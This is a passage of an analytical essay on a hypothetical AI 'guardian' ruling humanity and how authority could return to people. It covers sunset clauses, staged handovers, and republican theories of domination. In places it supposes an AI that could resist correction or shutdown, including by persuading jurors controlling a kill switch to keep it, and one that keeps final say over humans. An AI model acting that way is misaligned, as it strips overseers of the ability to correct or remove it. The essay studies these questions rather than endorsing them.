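A fixed end date avoids the problem of judging readiness. The builders write the date into the guardian's goals, and on that day it stops, which returns the final say to people. The deadline may also give people a reason to train officials and build institutions in time, but that reason is weak for most of the period. If the date is 200 years away, nobody alive at the start will suffer from being unprepared. The last two or three generations would have to do most of the preparation, and they would be the furthest in time from anyone who had governed.

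Some laws do expire on schedule. According to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*, the US Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain criticisms of the government a crime, expired as planned on 3 March 1801. That was the last day of John Adams's presidency. Adams's party had passed the law but lost the election to Thomas Jefferson, who opposed it, so the incoming government had no wish to extend it. The example is a limited guide to an AI guardianship, because the guardian would still be in power when its expiry date arrived.

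The end date might also fall during an epidemic. If the guardian may extend its term in emergencies, it has to decide what counts as one. Real emergencies helped stretch a planned six years of tutelage in China into decades. A compromise would allow a single extension of a few years. Even when emergency rule ends, some of its powers may remain. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it several times and ended it two years later, when a new law made some of the emergency powers permanent.

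### Laws that lapse unless people renew them

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that every major new law or institution should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. The period could instead depend on how much computing has taken place, which would make sense if AIs could fit centuries of change into a few years. MacAskill quotes a letter in which Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A generation was then considered to last 19 years. By Jefferson's reasoning, a guardianship would need the consent of each new generation.

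MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But the result was a permanent organisation, so Intelsat is evidence that temporary terms make an institution easier to start and renegotiate, not that they make it easier to end.

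Expiry clauses can help controversial laws pass because critics expect another chance to object, according to the foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). An expiry date could likewise make a guardianship easier to start, which could be dangerous. People might accept a guardian for 20 years that they would never accept permanently, and then find that they couldn't do without it.

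Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a current example of a law that people find hard to end. It lets American agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Congress passed several short extensions in 2026 while members argued about privacy, then let the law lapse on 12 June after a quarrel over who should be acting director of national intelligence.

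Even so, the surveillance continued. Existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. A court had approved the latest yearlong authorisation less than three months before the lapse, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute, says surveillance can therefore continue until March 2027. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the dispute.

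A guardianship would need a similar grace period, because hospitals and food supplies can't safely change hands overnight. The builders would have to limit that period and stop the guardian from granting itself long authorisations shortly before a vote.

Renewal votes may be worth holding even if the guardian always wins them. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that repeated reauthorisation of Section 702 has improved deliberation about it. Lauenroth also thinks an expiry clause would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorisation of military force against terrorists, which has none. A vote every 20 years would likewise require a guardian to explain its record and give people a regular occasion to study it.

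That benefit may fade. Many American states once required their agencies to justify their existence regularly. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, agencies learned to survive the reviews, which became routine, and several states repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits. An AI guardian would presumably be much better than a state agency at preparing for a review.

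What happens if people do nothing also matters. Every 16 years, Michigan asks its voters whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution, and one is called only if a majority votes yes. Voters refused in 1978, 1994 and 2010 (Hope, *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*, 2023) and again in November 2026 (Michigan Public, *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan*, 2026). Labour, business and campaign groups spent nearly $3 million opposing the latest proposal (House, *Michigan elections*, 2026). They feared that a convention would waste money and let special interests overturn provisions that voters had approved.

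Michigan's voters can still change their constitution despite these refusals, and in 2022 they amended it to protect access to abortion. But people who fear years of uncertainty over a state constitution would probably be far more frightened of dismissing a guardian that ran their hospitals. Under MacAskill's rule, the guardianship ends unless a majority votes to keep it. To offset people's growing comfort with the guardian, the founders could require a larger majority at each renewal, perhaps 50 per cent, then 60, then 70. With a 70 per cent threshold, though, 31 per cent of voters could remove a guardian that was keeping everyone alive.

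### Returning one kind of decision at a time

A guardian could first return decisions whose results appear quickly and whose mistakes people can fix, such as how to run local buses, and return the most dangerous decisions last. People would rebuild skills and institutions together, because each area they took back would need officials, budgets and a way to settle disputes. Early successes might also strengthen their wish to govern themselves.

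In these early fields, the readiness problem almost disappears. If 100 towns run their own water supplies for three years without a serious failure, that gives 300 town-years of evidence, enough to suggest that a town's yearly risk of one is below about 1 per cent. Some towns will fail, and those failures are useful too, because they show whether people can notice and correct a mistake.

But success with buses is weak evidence that people can control engineered viruses. Because the fields are also connected, a parliament that controls schools but not taxes can blame the guardian for every shortage, and people may never learn which of the two governs badly. Returning a service together with the money for it would reduce this problem. The guardian could also keep finding reasons why the next field was different, as High Representatives did in Bosnia, so the order and dates of the handovers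 should be settled before the first one.

### Regions without a guardian

Some regions could govern themselves entirely while the guardian looked after the rest. In a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill mentions a related idea, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" of many communities that each pursue their own ideal. People may leave whenever they wish, and no community can impose its ideal on another. MacAskill also mentions the writer Scott Alexander's similar idea, "Archipelago". He hopes that in such a world people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time.

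An unguarded region would have everything self-government requires at once, including the power to refuse the guardian's advice. It would also give the rest of humanity experienced people to learn from and an ordinary standard to compare itself with, both of which a civilisation leaving its guardian would otherwise lack.

People's freedom to leave causes a problem, though. If a region's economy collapses, its inhabitants can move to the guarded regions, where life is comfortable. Moving would protect them from failure much as a rescue would, and the most capable might go first. If the region stopped them from leaving, the guardian would be allowing it to imprison them. Children would be a hard case even with open borders, since they did not choose to live there and can't easily move.

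Several regions could collect evidence faster than one. If 30 regions lived without a guardian for 100 years, they would provide 300 region-decades, as many trials as one civilisation would in 3,000 years. This works for failures that stay within a region, such as a banking collapse, but not for a plague that would kill everyone wherever it started. If each region had a 1 per cent chance per decade of releasing such a plague, the chance that at least one would do so in a given decade would be 26 per cent. To bring the combined risk below 1 per cent per decade, each region's risk would have to be below about 0.03 per cent. It would take 30 regions 3,000 years to show that, so running the trials side by side would save no time. The guardian would therefore have to keep watching for weapons that could kill everyone, even in regions it had agreed to leave alone.

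### Teaching without deciding

A guardian could also stop making decisions and only teach. It could train judges, explain old constitutions, and ask a finance minister what she expects a tax to do before she votes on it. Teaching rebuilds skill fastest if people are also practising, and it worked badly in the models when people still delegated everything. It doesn't create courts or parliaments, though people could ask the guardian for help designing them.

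The main danger is that the guardian's advice will in effect become the decision. If the guardian is nearly always right, a minister who ignores its advice and fails will look foolish, so ministers will stop ignoring it. The guardian could refuse to recommend anything and only list the considerations on each side. But it would still choose which ones to mention, and children in the Dutch puzzle experiments lost confidence even when they got only hints. It might do better to wait for people to ask, and to stay out of some subjects completely once enough human teachers knew them.

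A guardian that only taught would not stop any disasters, so it would not really be a guardian. Anyone worried about mistakes that nobody survives would want to combine teaching with last-resort protection against them.

### Permitting every survivable mistake

The most permissive backstop guardian would let people make any mistake their civilisation could recover from. They would get real practice in every field at once and have to repair the damage themselves. This design leaves more of government to humans than any other that keeps some protection.

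A guardian that intervened only to prevent the end of civilisation would have allowed both world wars, since civilisation survived them. An aligned guardian would probably prevent lesser disasters too, which would leave people fewer mistakes to learn from.

Wherever the line is, the guardian can only estimate whether a decision will cross it. Suppose it blocks any decision with at least a 1 per cent chance of ruin. Of the blocked decisions with exactly that chance, about 99 in 100 would have turned out fine. People would think the guardian was nearly always wrong, and nobody could identify the one decision that would have killed them. If it allowed ten decisions that each had a 0.9 per cent chance of ruin, the combined risk would be nearly 9 per cent. A lower threshold would make people safer, but the guardian would block even more harmless decisions.

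Unlike a fixed date, this design includes nothing that would end the guardianship. People might become excellent at every decision below the line without ever making one above it.

### Rules that nobody can plead with

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks how a very powerful agent could help people without weakening them. He begins with courts, which often follow earlier rulings even when a new judge might find a better answer. The usual justification is that people can plan their lives around predictable law, which he says is not meant to make the world perfect.

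Yudkowsky identifies two ways help can do harm. It can be so strong that people's choices no longer affect the result, or people can trust it so much that they stop making an effort. The guardian could try to prevent the second by pretending it would not help, but Yudkowsky thinks people may reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first problem with an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. Her work makes no difference to the total, because if she had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the full million. A different AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns another $999,750. Yudkowsky argues that the second AI helps her more but constrains her less, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

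The same is true of governments. Suppose a country's own policies would provide public services worth 80 if it governed well and 60 if it governed badly. If the guardian tops these up to 100, voters get 100 either way and have no reason to care who is in office. If it always adds 30, they get 110 or 90, so they still benefit from good government.

Yudkowsky's tentative solution is for a superintelligence to give people a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and otherwise not to interfere. He points out that people know how gravity works and that it won't adjust to their needs, so they learn to build aeroplanes that fly instead of praying to gravity to spare them.

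A guardian whose limits were as fixed as a law of nature would largely solve the Samaritan's dilemma, because nobody would rely on persuading it to make exceptions. People would learn the limits and become skilled at living within them.

A serious difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that the improvements people want probably depend on complicated human ideas, so enforcing them might take intelligence. Unlike gravity, a rule against weapons of mass destruction works only if someone decides what counts as a weapon. They would have to decide, for example, whether the rule covers a new vaccine method that could also produce a plague. That enforcer would be a guardian again, with all its discretion. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that people find judges fairly predictable because they think in similar ways, and that a mind much smarter than theirs would be less predictable.

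The design also leaves people unable to change the rules, which would work like laws of nature, unless the rules include a way to do so. Yudkowsky had come closer to describing an ending shortly before, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he imagined a superintelligence that set up better rules, faded into the background and finally vanished when people no longer needed it. But he said he was not entitled to program this in, since it was only his own opinion and the AI should follow what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. On his view, a guardian's builders should not guarantee that it leaves, even if they are sure that it should.

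### A waystation that keeps options open

A temporary guardianship might aim for what MacAskill's Forethought essay *Viatopia* (2026) calls a viatopia, a society well placed to get close to its best future even if nobody knows yet what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager's education, which is worth having before the teenager knows what career to choose. He argues that societies that tried to build a fixed utopia have mostly got it wrong, and that solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once.

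His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes very low catastrophic risk, a wide variety of possible futures, and people who are able and willing to reflect on their values. A guardian could keep catastrophic risk low while people worked on the others. On this view, a guardianship that kept everyone safe but left them unable to choose a different future would have partly failed.

MacAskill's formal definition is less demanding. He counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society under a permanent guardian would qualify if it were certain to reach a future worth 60 per cent of the best, even though its people would never move on from the guardianship. MacAskill allows that some people judge a future partly by how it came about, and might deny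 that one imposed by a benevolent dictator could be near-best. They could say the same of a future imposed by a guardian. The definition alone doesn't settle whether self-government is part of what makes a future good.

MacAskill's list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements, which conflicts with keeping options open if the guardian is one of those arrangements. A time limit would ease this conflict. He notes that superintelligence could speed up thinking so much that a period of reflection might not need to be long. If it took 20 years instead of several centuries, most of the people who had governed before would still be alive at the end. But if AIs did most of the reflecting, people might receive excellent conclusions without getting any better at reaching their own.

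### Restoring abilities directly

Advanced technology might make this retraining unnecessary. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a world in which technology has matured and human nature has become "entirely malleable". According to Hammerton's (2024) review, the book discusses AI-directed brain editing that could give people new information and skills without study. If that is possible, a people could quickly regain its political skills even if it had lost all of them.

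In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom describes how a machine might add a skill to someone's brain. It would first have to read how millions, billions or even trillions of connections were arranged. It would then have to work out what they encoded, and how to change them to add the skill without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much. Finally, it would have to make the changes physically. Bostrom thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then the best methods are still reading, thinking and talking.

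This is a strong reply, at least with regard to skill, to the claim that a protected people could never relearn how to govern. Probably only the guardian could do the editing, but it would be there, and willing if it wanted people to govern.

The method would work better for tax law than for political judgement. Deciding which promises to believe or how much risk to accept depends partly on a person's values, so a guardian that installed good judgement would also install some of its own views about what is good. People would have no independent way to check those views. If everyone received the same judgement, they might all make the same mistakes.

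Editing would not provide institutions either. Newly skilled citizens would still have to agree on a constitution and learn whether they could trust one another to obey it. The guardian could perhaps implant the wish to govern, but it could use the same technology to make people want to be governed, and it is hard to see why one implanted wish would be more their own than the other. An edit would be easier to defend if people chose it themselves after some experience of governing.

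### A schedule from the first field to the last

These designs work better together than alone. Suppose a guardian has ruled for 200 years, nobody alive has ever governed, and people agree to the following schedule. The guardian teaches throughout. Each stage begins on its date unless a jury of citizens accepts the guardian's case for a delay. Each stage can be delayed only once, by at most ten years. After people receive a power, the guardian can take it back only if a vote allows it, and for at most five years.

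| Years | What people take over | What the guardian still does | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Parks, buses, water and a local tax | Everything else | Hardly anyone stands for office |
| 10–30 | Schools, hospitals and civil courts | National government | After a scandal, people ask the guardian to return |
| 30–60 | National laws, budgets and police | Money, energy, food reserves and catastrophic risks | People have the powers they care about most |
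| 60–90 | Money, energy and food reserves | Catastrophic risks | A failure would hurt everyone at once |
| 90–120 | Preventing catastrophes | Stops only what people miss | No record can prove that people are ready |
| From 120 | Everything | Nothing, unless people ask it to stay | Fear leads people to renew the last stage |

The years are illustrative, but they fit a human career. Someone elected to a town council at 25 in the first year could be a national minister at 55, and could then train the people who take charge of energy 30 years later. The first stage has to be short. In the models of delegation, even compulsory practice on a fifth of all tasks left people with less than a third of full skill, and in this stage people would do much less than a fifth of the work of government.

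The second stage is the first serious test of the guardian. A hospital run by humans will make a fatal mistake that the guardian would have avoided, and parents will ask why their child had to die so that humans could practise. The guardian could reduce the harm by letting any patient ask for its care in a life-threatening emergency. But if it went back to running the hospitals every time something went wrong, the schedule would never get past this stage.

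Another, less noticeable delay is likely around year 60. By then people make their own laws and spend their own taxes, and the guardian's remaining duties are technical, frightening to take on and mostly invisible. Few politicians would win votes by demanding control of food reserves that have never run out. The automatic dates are most useful at this stage because the next one begins even if nobody campaigns for it.

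The last handover is the hardest because thirty years of preventing catastrophes provide little evidence. A clean record over that period rules out only risks above 63 per cent a decade. Drills would add some evidence, but a jury still could not honestly say that it proved people ready. If all five later stages used their permitted delays, the guardian would leave in year 170, and the jury would know little more than it did in year 120.

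People might avoid this by making the worst mistakes survivable instead of proving that they would never make them. Vaccines that could be produced within days, sealed shelters with their own food, or settlements far from Earth could prevent any single failure from killing everyone. The guardian could spend the first 120 years helping to build such defences, and people could then learn from disasters as earlier civilisations did. However, MacAskill wants to delay widespread space settlement, because the way people divide up space could shape the future for a very long time. Some dangers also cannot be made survivable. If one of these remained, people would have to accept a risk that nobody could measure well, or keep the guardian in reserve.

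## Whether people can govern themselves while a stronger guardian stands by

Suppose people keep the guardian in reserve and run everything else themselves. It may go decades without stepping in. They have the skill, the institutions and the wish to govern. They can ignore the guardian's advice on every ordinary question, but they can't overrule it when it decides that something they want to do would destroy them.

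Palau left its defence to the United States when it became independent, and few people would deny that it governs itself. But the AI guardian would decide what counts as a disaster, and it would be strong enough to interfere in anything else. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether unused power of this kind makes people unfree.

### Pettit's doorkeeper

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to open doors, and held that people are free as long as nobody closes a door to them, even one they don't plan to use. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Philip Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and counts it as domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether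 or not they use it. A slave with a kind master is unfree for this reason, and so, to a lesser degree, is an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions but never would.

The same idea applies to whole peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Republicans, philosophers in Pettit's tradition, think independence made these people freer, because nobody abroad can now decide to govern them more harshly. If freedom meant being left alone, independence would have made them less free.

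A backstop guardian resembles that neglectful empire. If it returns daily government to people, they can do much more for themselves, but on Pettit's account they remain dominated as long as it could take everything back. Even if its instructions covered only catastrophes, a machine able to stop every government on Earth from making a plague could presumably also take over ordinary decisions such as setting taxes.

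Every state has great power over its citizens, but Pettit thinks they can still be free if they control that power together. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he discusses a state's power to keep people inside its borders, treat some worse than others and choose the laws everyone must obey. Citizens can limit these powers through a right to leave, independent courts, elections and the right to challenge decisions. If the system works, a man who learns that the state will build a prison near his house has good reason to see it as tough luck rather than just the result of officials' hostility to him.

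Although people overruled by an aligned guardian might also call the decision tough luck, since it would bear nobody any ill will, Pettit's test is meant for a system whose control people share equally. They would have no share in controlling the guardian, and they couldn't move out of its reach because it would have to watch for weapons everywhere.

### Sparrow's objection to friendly masters

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He uses Pettit's account to argue that even a perfectly friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, and rejects several ways of avoiding that conclusion.

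Sparrow says an AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He thinks an AI that asked people what they want and carried it out would be better but not enough, because a government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who reject its reasons can stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so on his argument either kind of aligned guardian would dominate them.

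Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to act against their interests. It would not be enough for the AI to be certain never to want to harm anyone, since it still could if it wanted to. He doubts that anyone could build a machine with such a design, or that it would count as a real agent. Its fixed idea of people's interests might also turn out to be wrong.

Sparrow expects people to pander to the AI, as dogs do to their owners. That seems unlikely with an aligned guardian, because flattery wouldn't change what it did. But legislators would probably avoid proposing anything they expected it to block. The guardian's influence could then extend well beyond its few interventions.

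### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which in simplified form are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
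5. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

"Arbitrarily" here means without the control of the people affected. It doesn't mean randomly or unfairly.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and able to intervene in the world, even if God never does. Nobody can vote such a God out of office or meet God as an equal. The same steps therefore imply that people should not want God to exist, so anyone who would welcome a good God has to reject one of those steps.

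Luck rejects the first, at least as a demand for complete freedom. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI can't act against human interests. People grow decadent and fearful, and they attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort, until they have destroyed or subjugated all other sentient life. In a second future, the AI can stop them, and does. Luck thinks this second future is plainly better, although its people are dominated. In his view, people should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as possible while something can still stop them when stopping them is right.

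He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children need parents with some unchecked power over them, because removing all of it would destroy the intimacy and care that children need even more than freedom. She still thinks parents should dominate their children as little as possible.

### Which premises hold

The comparison with God will not persuade everyone. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that if God existed, people would have to abolish him, and a consistent republican could agree. People would also design the guardian and could give it less power, whereas they have no say in whether God exists.

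Luck's two futures support something weaker than guardianship, because his AI protects aliens from humans rather than humans from themselves. Stopping people from harming themselves is harder to justify than stopping them from killing others, which police already do. Luck says he is not arguing that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Much of what a backstop guardian would do still fits his example, since most victims of an engineered plague would have had no part in making it. The example fits less well when a whole people knowingly takes a risk, although its children would not have agreed to it.

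Whether a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily depends on what makes power arbitrary, which republicans disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. Others think the people affected must control it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a guardian's founders made it incapable of acting outside a short published rule. It would dominate no one on the first view, but it would dominate the living on the second, because they could not change the rule.

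Sparrow's doubt that such a machine would be an agent is not a strong objection because, as Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. But a guardian that just happens to be benevolent would not satisfy either view. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that people need protection that would hold even if the powerful party's preferences changed.

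The step from wanting freedom to refusing any dominator is the weakest, because people can dominate each other too. If mass destruction were as easy as in Bostrom's example, everyone would live at the mercy of their neighbours. Pettit wants a state partly to protect citizens from one another, and only then asks who will protect them from the state. In a world like Bostrom's, removing the guardian might leave people more dominated than before. Sparrow doesn't consider this case, though he allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. Sparrow and Luck therefore disagree mostly about how to weigh freedom against safety.

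The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, might not think a guardian makes people inferior. Kolodny's main complaint is against ranking below another person, and he thinks only natural persons can stand in that relation, so people under an AI guardian could all be equals. But a superintelligence is about as alien a power as one can think of, and Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be wrong for other reasons.

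### Rost's six conditions

Even if some domination is worth accepting, people would want to know whether the guardian's authority was legitimate. Rost considers an AI that far exceeds human abilities but has a narrow task, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it regularly. He assumes that the AI tries to do its job. This is close to a backstop guardian with every obvious safeguard, but Rost thinks it still fails at least four of the six conditions for legitimate authority.

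| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty with a superintelligence | How Rost classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can judge the reasons for its decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Its abilities give it power they can't control | Structural failure, needs new theory |
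| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | It is better at everything, so its task keeps growing | Structural failure, may yield to design |
| Resilience | Government survives if it breaks down | Too much depends on a single system | Structural failure, may yield to design |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face penalties | Overseers may not be able to assess its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
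| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it wanted to | Depends on technical progress |

Better design may resolve the concern about resilience, because several AIs that check each other could replace the single system. It may also resolve the concern about subsidiarity, because independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's task. But those limits would be under constant pressure. Legislatures might hand over field after field because the AI had done so well, a crisis might seem to justify going beyond the AI's task, and the borders between fields are vague. A constitution could forbid legislatures to hand over more, but it would then restrict the people's own decisions in order to protect their self-government.

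Legitimacy and non-domination are harder because existing theories, Rost thinks, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A patient citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion. Researchers may learn to read AI reasoning that is merely hidden, but publishing reasoning that no human mind could follow would not help. Pettit's remedy for domination is to reform the institution or replace its officials. Rost says there is nothing to reform or replace when the power comes from the difference in ability itself, and nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest such an agent's decisions.

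Rost may be too pessimistic about the legitimacy of a backstop guardian, which would have few decisions to justify. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. A laboratory, for example, could confirm that a virus was as deadly as the guardian said. It would be harder to check a prediction that a new technology would cause a war in 40 years. The guardian might also have to keep some evidence secret, because showing people why an experiment was dangerous could teach them how to carry it out.

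Rost's framework leaves out how people develop under the guardian, which also affects the difference in ability. A guardian that trained independent virologists and gave them real cases to judge would make its own decisions easier to contest. If it handled every threat alone for a century, no human would have experience in handling threats, the one subject on which it could overrule everyone.

### Courts and central banks

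Democracies already let some unelected bodies overrule or ignore elected politicians. A constitutional court can strike down a law that most voters support, and an independent central bank can raise interest rates just before an election. Most people still think such countries govern themselves.

Legislators can keep a central bank under control because they understand roughly what it does. With the help of economists, they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and influence the choice of a successor. They can also change the bank's goals. New Zealand's parliament told its central bank to support employment as well as stable prices in 2018, then dropped the employment goal in 2023.

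Republican theorists disagree about whether courts should have strong powers to strike down laws, but people can overrule courts. The US Supreme Court rejected a federal income tax in 1895, and Americans reversed the decision by amending their constitution in 1913. Canada has a quicker method, which lets parliament or a provincial legislature keep a law in force despite certain constitutional rights for up to five years, after which the exception lapses unless it is renewed. This works because the country can survive five years of harm from a bad law. If people wrongly overruled a guardian about a deadly virus, they might not survive to correct the mistake.

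Judges are also human. They retire, live under the laws they interpret and depend on officials to carry out their rulings. A guardian with its own machines would have none of these limits.

Rost adds that checks on human institutions can fail separately. Politicians can still replace a central bank's governor even if the bank explains itself badly. If a body is subject to three independent checks and each misses a tenth of its serious abuses, all three together would miss only one abuse in 1,000. But if every check depends on the same overseers understanding the same machine, all three could miss the same abuses, and one in ten would go undetected.

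In an emergency, the Romans appointed a dictator, who had almost unlimited power for at most six months to save the existing order. According to tradition, Cincinnatus won his war in 16 days in 458 BC and went straight home. Rost argues that this arrangement worked because dictators were not much abler than other Romans, lived among people who expected them to resign, and would have suffered for refusing. Julius Caesar, who had an army and no equal rival left, became dictator for life in 44 BC. An aligned guardian wouldn't share Caesar's ambition, but people would have no more power to make it leave than the Romans had to make Caesar resign.

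### A guardian that people could remove

Pettit describes someone who gives up power without being dominated. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but she controls the arrangement because he has to answer to her for how he carries it out. People could likewise instruct a guardian to leave only after two votes held a year apart. The delay would protect them from a decision made in panic, and they could use the year to prepare their own defences.

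This works only if people could force the guardian to leave. If it could ignore the second vote but chooses not to, they still depend on its goodwill. They would need a way to stop it that it couldn't block, such as a physical switch or a supply of essential parts that only humans made. But anyone who wanted to destroy civilisation would then try to capture the switch.

A large jury could reduce that danger. Suppose 1 per cent of people are would-be destroyers, a deliberately high figure, and a random jury of 100 citizens controls the switch that turns the guardian off. If any one juror could use it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that a destroyer could do so. If 60 jurors had to agree, the destroyers would have practically no chance of controlling it. Yet if 70 per cent of all people wanted the guardian gone, a jury of this kind would switch it off about 99 times in 100. The guardian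 could still block a shutdown by persuading 41 jurors to keep it, so people would need sources of advice that didn't depend on the guardian.

If there were several guardians instead of one, people could remove or correct a faulty one while the rest protected them, but they would still live under guardians. The others might also combine against them. Lovett and Pettit discuss a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. They argue that the masters don't dominate him as a team until they know that the others are willing to act together and have a plan. But they admit that three masters could easily arrange this, so the slave would still have reason to be afraid. AIs could probably arrange it in seconds, and they would need to coordinate anyway if stopping a plague took more than one of them.

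People could also limit what the guardian can do. It might detect threats everywhere but rely on human officers to stop them, as Mill's despot relied on human subjects. If it tried to govern, the officers could refuse. Lovett and Pettit think citizens ultimately restrain a state in this way, because each protester can expect others to join in. They warn, however, that apathy can destroy that expectation. Human officers would also be slower than machines, and the delay could be fatal if a threat gave only hours of warning.

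How safe people can be under a guardian they can remove depends on whom it has to stop. If the danger comes from a few people, a large majority can keep the power to dismiss the guardian without giving that power to the few. Dismissing the guardian would expose the majority to the danger, but the majority would have chosen that risk. If the danger is that the majority itself will make a fatal mistake, such as approving a technology with a hidden flaw, a guardian that the majority can remove can only warn it. A guardian could always prevent such a mistake only if the majority couldn't remove it. That guardian would also have the final say over everything else, unless its builders had found a way to limit its power.
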